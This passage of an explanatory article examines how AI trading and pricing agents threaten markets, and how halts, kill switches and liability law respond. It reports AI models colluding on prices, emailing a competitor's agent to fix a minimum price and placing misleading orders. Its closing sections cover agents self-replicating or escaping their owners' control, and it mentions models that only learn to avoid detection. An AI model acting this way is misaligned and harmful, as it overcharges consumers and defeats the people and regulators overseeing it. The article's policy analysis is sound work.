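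US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a similar list of dangers in November, including herding and manipulation by algorithms that learn. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a notable risk. Their worries included cyberattacks and a fall in share prices if AI companies earn less than expected, so the figure is only weak evidence of concern about trading agents.

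Barr also warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs. Suppose a bank has enough cash to repay 15% of its deposits, and customers holding 30% of deposits decide to withdraw them because of a rumour. If a tenth of that money leaves each day, the bank has five days to disprove the rumour or borrow more cash. If the customers' agents move it all within an hour, the bank runs out of cash almost at once. Each agent has done what its customer wanted, but the run harms slower customers and businesses that relied on the bank for loans.

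These statements are warnings from people whose job is to look for trouble early, and none describes a market that AI agents have already destabilised.

### Circuit breakers

Breeden raised the possibility of new safeguards similar to *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices move too far. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7%.

A halt does not by itself stop agents from overreacting. If 110 agents stop for 15 minutes and then resume with the same rule, each gap will still be 1.2 times the last. A halt helps if it gives other buyers time to arrive or somebody time to correct the agents. It also helps if the agents come back at different times, as the two groups of 55 did.

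A five-second halt seems to have worked during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The exchange that traded the main share-index futures paused trading in them. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. They might have done so anyway, but the pause was long enough for some automated buyers to return.

In January 2016, China had a new rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the markets reached that limit within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell for fear of being trapped by the halt. AI agents could sell even faster, since they can all read the rule and calculate how close the limit is. An agent holding a contract that pays out after a large fall would also have a reason to push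 the price down.

Trading halts work only where an exchange or a regulator can stop all the trading. Cryptocurrencies trade on many exchanges around the clock, so halting trading on one exchange would mostly send its traders elsewhere. Halts also do little against false car sellers, because the damage they do builds up slowly and never causes a sudden fall in price.

### Kill switches

A *kill switch* turns off one firm's trading program, or one type of program across a whole market. Hall was already saying in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits as well as human oversight, including a kill switch (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*).

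There is a strong case for each firm having a switch that shuts off its automated trading. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The switch would also work on an AI agent if somebody noticed the problem in time and the agent had no other way to trade.

Switching off many agents at once is riskier, because they may include the market makers who were slowing the fall. A stop limit that sells everything after a 5% loss can also cause trouble if a hundred firms use it, because they will all sell at the same moment. Firms could avoid this by choosing different limits and by having their agents stop opening new positions before selling existing ones.

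## Who is responsible when no person chose the strategy

A kill switch can stop an agent, but it doesn't discourage anyone from setting up another. Deterrence depends on *qF* in the entry condition, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Before the authorities can punish anybody, someone has to notice the harm, and the authorities have to trace it to a person or firm. They usually have to prove that the person or firm agreed to the scheme or meant it to happen, too.

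Suppose the chance of noticing the harm is 20%, the chance of tracing it is 50%, and the chance of proving agreement or intent is 50%. The chance of a fine, *q*, is then 5%, so the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $50,000, which is enough to deter a scheme that earns $20,000. If an agent devised the scheme and the chance of proof falls to 5%, the expected fine is only $5,000, less than the scheme earns. A principal who wants to profit from such schemes therefore has a reason to keep her instructions vague.

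### What counts as price-fixing

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol stations that keep their prices high by watching each other's signs don't break this law if each decides on its own. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained in 1988 that courts allow this because they can't devise a workable order to stop it, not because it is harmless. A judge can forbid a seller to talk to her competitor, but can hardly order her to ignore how the competitor will react when she sets her prices.

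EU and British law also ban *concerted practices*, in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never reach an agreement. This still requires some contact. In the Eturas case, a Lithuanian booking system capped travel agencies' discounts at 3% and messaged them about the cap. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume an agency had taken part if it knew about the message and didn't object. Proof that the system had sent the message was not enough by itself.

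### The RealPage cases

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two alleged agreements. In one, landlords shared confidential data, such as newly signed leases, which the software used to price their competitors' flats. In the other, they agreed to use software that aligned their prices. Each landlord could join both by signing a contract with RealPage, without speaking to another landlord. The department alleged that everyone involved knew what the software was for.

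RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With a few exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from current leases. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its conduct for three years. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina is still pursuing its own case (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

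These terms partly solve Breyer's problem because a court can tell a software company which data to leave out, even though it can't tell a landlord what to think about.

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) argues that using the software is likely to align landlords' prices, and that Willow Bridge and the other landlords "understand this likely effect". If courts accepted this argument, a landlord's understanding of that effect would be strong evidence of an agreement. If the judge approves the settlement, the department's case against Willow Bridge will end without a ruling on the argument, though states that joined the lawsuit could still pursue their own claims.

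Delegating prices to software can also count against a landlord. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reports that a judge let New Jersey's claims proceed because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage. But using the same supplier isn't enough to make competitors liable. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, which didn't pass confidential data between them.

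Renters have also sued. Forty-one landlords agreed to pay them $359.9 million while denying liability, and a judge gave final approval in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* The payments are based on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* (Public.Law) has made it illegal to use a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce somebody else into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The term covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price.

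Because the definition isn't limited to confidential data, two shops that rent the same language model and let it read each other's websites might meet it. They would break the law only if they also conspired or used coercion. According to a legislative analysis quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a business's own pricing tools "remain unaffected".

California's change to court procedure may matter more. A plaintiff bringing a conspiracy claim in federal court generally has to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action (Morgan Lewis, 2025). California no longer requires this, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The difference is important when the evidence is inside a competitor's software, because a customer can't see it until a lawsuit forces the competitor to hand it over.

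New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing but goes further. Under the text FindLaw publishes as *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, a landlord breaks the law by "knowingly or with reckless disregard" setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed on anything. According to the law firm Rosenberg & Estis, it is enough that a landlord was aware of a substantial risk that the software works this way.

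In September 2026 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, barred the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision for now. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects. She read the provision as applying even to a landlord advised by a consultant who has analysed only public rents (Lowenstein Sandler, *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law*, 2026). She called the decision a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026). The attorney general asked her to reconsider, and RealPage was still opposing the request in late October (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026). A separate ban on helping landlords to agree not to compete remains in force.

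New Jersey's version, which takes effect in July 2027, focuses on competitors' confidential data. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says this may make the law harder to challenge on the same grounds. But it would probably not cover agents that keep prices high by watching public prices, as the sellers in the pricing experiments did.

### When manipulation requires intent

American law on market manipulation generally depends on the trader's state of mind. Spoofing, for example, requires intent to cancel the order, though some anti-fraud rules also cover recklessness.

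In the EU and Britain, regulators can fine a trader for orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about a price, even if she didn't mean to mislead anyone. She has a defence if she had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. To fine her for spreading false information, a regulator has to show that she knew or ought to have known it was false. Criminal penalties generally require intent or recklessness.

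### From an order to a vague instruction

The law is clearest when a principal orders the scheme. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon. He and his competitors had agreed on prices and used software to keep to them. In 2016 Britain's competition authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371 for a similar agreement, also carried out with software.

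If the principal says only "maximise profit", her liability depends on what the agent does. It might email a competitor's agent and agree on a minimum price, as models did in the vending-machine simulations. The firm would probably be liable for this in Europe, because the European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing program like an employee under the firm's control. In the United States, most states' laws on electronic commerce let two programs form a binding contract that no person has read. A court could reason similarly about an illegal agreement, though none seems to have done so.

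Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, likewise conclude that a firm can't escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented the result. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also takes the view that using an algorithm doesn't excuse a firm that wrongly refuses refunds.

If the agent only watches its competitor's prices, as the copies of GPT-4 did, the firm probably hasn't broken competition law in any of these places. The argument used against Willow Bridge would be hard to apply here, because the two sellers shared no confidential data and nobody designed GPT-4 to align their prices.

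The law on market manipulation differs more sharply between Europe and the United States. If an agent told only to maximise profit places misleading orders, a European or British regulator can fine the firm without proving intent. An American prosecutor must prove intent, and neither the principal nor her staff had any. Recklessness would be easier to show if the principal knew that agents sometimes place such orders.

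Rules based on knowledge can also discourage firms from testing their agents. A shopkeeper who never tests her agent can say that she didn't understand the likely effect of using it, while one who tests it, finds that it colludes and uses it anyway cannot. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if a person already believed that something was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it, so the rule would not cover a shopkeeper who was simply not curious.

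When the authorities can't identify a principal, it is usually because she has hidden. Even if the law is clear about what she did, *q* is still zero.

### Three proposals

Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England said in a 2024 speech that if a trading algorithm behaves harmfully, "the trading manager will be held responsible". In his view, a manager who chooses a complicated model over a simple one is responsible for anything that goes wrong as a result. He was giving his personal view of the existing position in Britain, not proposing a new rule. He also suggested training trading models to follow the regulator's rule book, then testing whether they have learned to comply with the rules or only to avoid detection.

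In practice, holding managers responsible means asking whether they were careful. British regulators can punish a senior manager for a breach in her department only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This test suits trading firms, which employ people to check models, better than it suits a shop owner who rents a pricing agent and cannot inspect it.

A stricter option is liability without fault, which makes a firm pay for harm its agent does even if the firm was careful. Employers are already liable without fault for many wrongs their employees commit at work. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable without fault for defects. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone who paid too much for petrol.

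Registration would link each agent to a principal. EU and British financial rules already require something similar. Firms must tell the regulator that they use algorithmic trading, and their reports must identify the algorithm behind each trade. There is also a standard for listing agents on Ethereum, but putting a claim about an agent on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of mostly academic researchers. Dishonest principals will also have little reason to register unless banks and marketplaces turn unregistered agents away.

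These proposals change different parts of *q*. The table uses the earlier example of a scheme that an agent devised by itself, with a 20% chance that somebody notices and a penalty of $1 million.

| | Chance of tracing | Chance of proof | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | $5,000 |
| Perfect registration | 100% | 5% | $10,000 |
| Liability without fault | 50% | 100% | $100,000 |
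| Both | 100% | 100% | $200,000 |

Registration does little while the authorities still have to prove intent. Even without that requirement, it would do little if the registered principal were a company with $5,000 in the bank, because the company's expected loss would be at most $1,000. Such a company would also have to carry insurance or post a deposit.

Liability without fault is also hard to apply to high prices, because a court still has to say what the seller did wrong. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing a competitor for cutting its price. Courts could test a program for such properties, which they can't do with a person. But some programs in the pricing experiments kept prices high even though their punishments were too weak to make undercutting unprofitable, so such a ban might miss part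 of the problem.

### Whether the law already reaches too far

Nine years ago, a columnist in Mint feared that the law couldn't deal with programs that learnt to collude. Now that AI agents exist, the columnist worries that current legal doctrine "may reach too far".

Suppose 1,000 shops rent the same pricing agent, and ten of them end up with collusive prices because of how their local competitors' software happens to respond. Fining those ten $1 million each would ruin them for making the same choice as the other 990. Other honest shops might then avoid pricing agents, including ones that would have lowered their prices. New York's blocked provision raises a similar concern, since a landlord could violate it by following advice based on public information.

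A court could instead make the ten shops give back the extra profit and penalise them only if they had ignored warning signs. But as in the streaming fraud, repayment alone deters little when most cases go unnoticed. It may be better to put some of the liability on the company that supplies the agent, because it can spread the cost of testing across its customers. A $100,000 test is far too expensive for one shop, but comes to $100 each for 1,000 shops.

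The objection also gets weaker as evidence accumulates. In 2020 a shopkeeper could reasonably have said that nobody expected a language model to keep prices high. Researchers have since published experiments in which models did so when told to maximise profit. A large retailer would now find that claim harder to make, though a small shop might still be believed.

### Agents without a principal

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down *unstoppable autonomous agents*. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its owner's control. Such an agent might also have access to cryptocurrency and social media accounts.

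Their account of the threat describes no agent that has met this definition. They cite experiments in which models made a working copy of themselves on the same machine. Models could also do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers, but they couldn't complete the process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, so this limit may not last.

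Many supposedly autonomous agents may not be autonomous. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed crypto investment projects and found that the vast majority of their "agents" didn't trade by themselves. Even for four projects with public blockchain addresses, the researchers couldn't rule out that a person was approving the trades. An investigator who finds an agent with no apparent owner should therefore probably keep looking for one.

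If an agent has no owner, Allen and colleagues think it is unclear whom the law could reach. American rules on moving money apply to whoever operates a service, and an agent that runs a service by itself may have no operator under those rules. Authorities could still go after the money, because agents' payment systems mostly use digital tokens pegged to the dollar, and the companies behind the two largest, Circle and Tether, can freeze them.

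Freezing an agent's money stops it from spending, but won't deter other agents unless they were trained to avoid such losses. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest limits that apply before harm occurs, such as caps on how much an agent can spend and how often it can transact.
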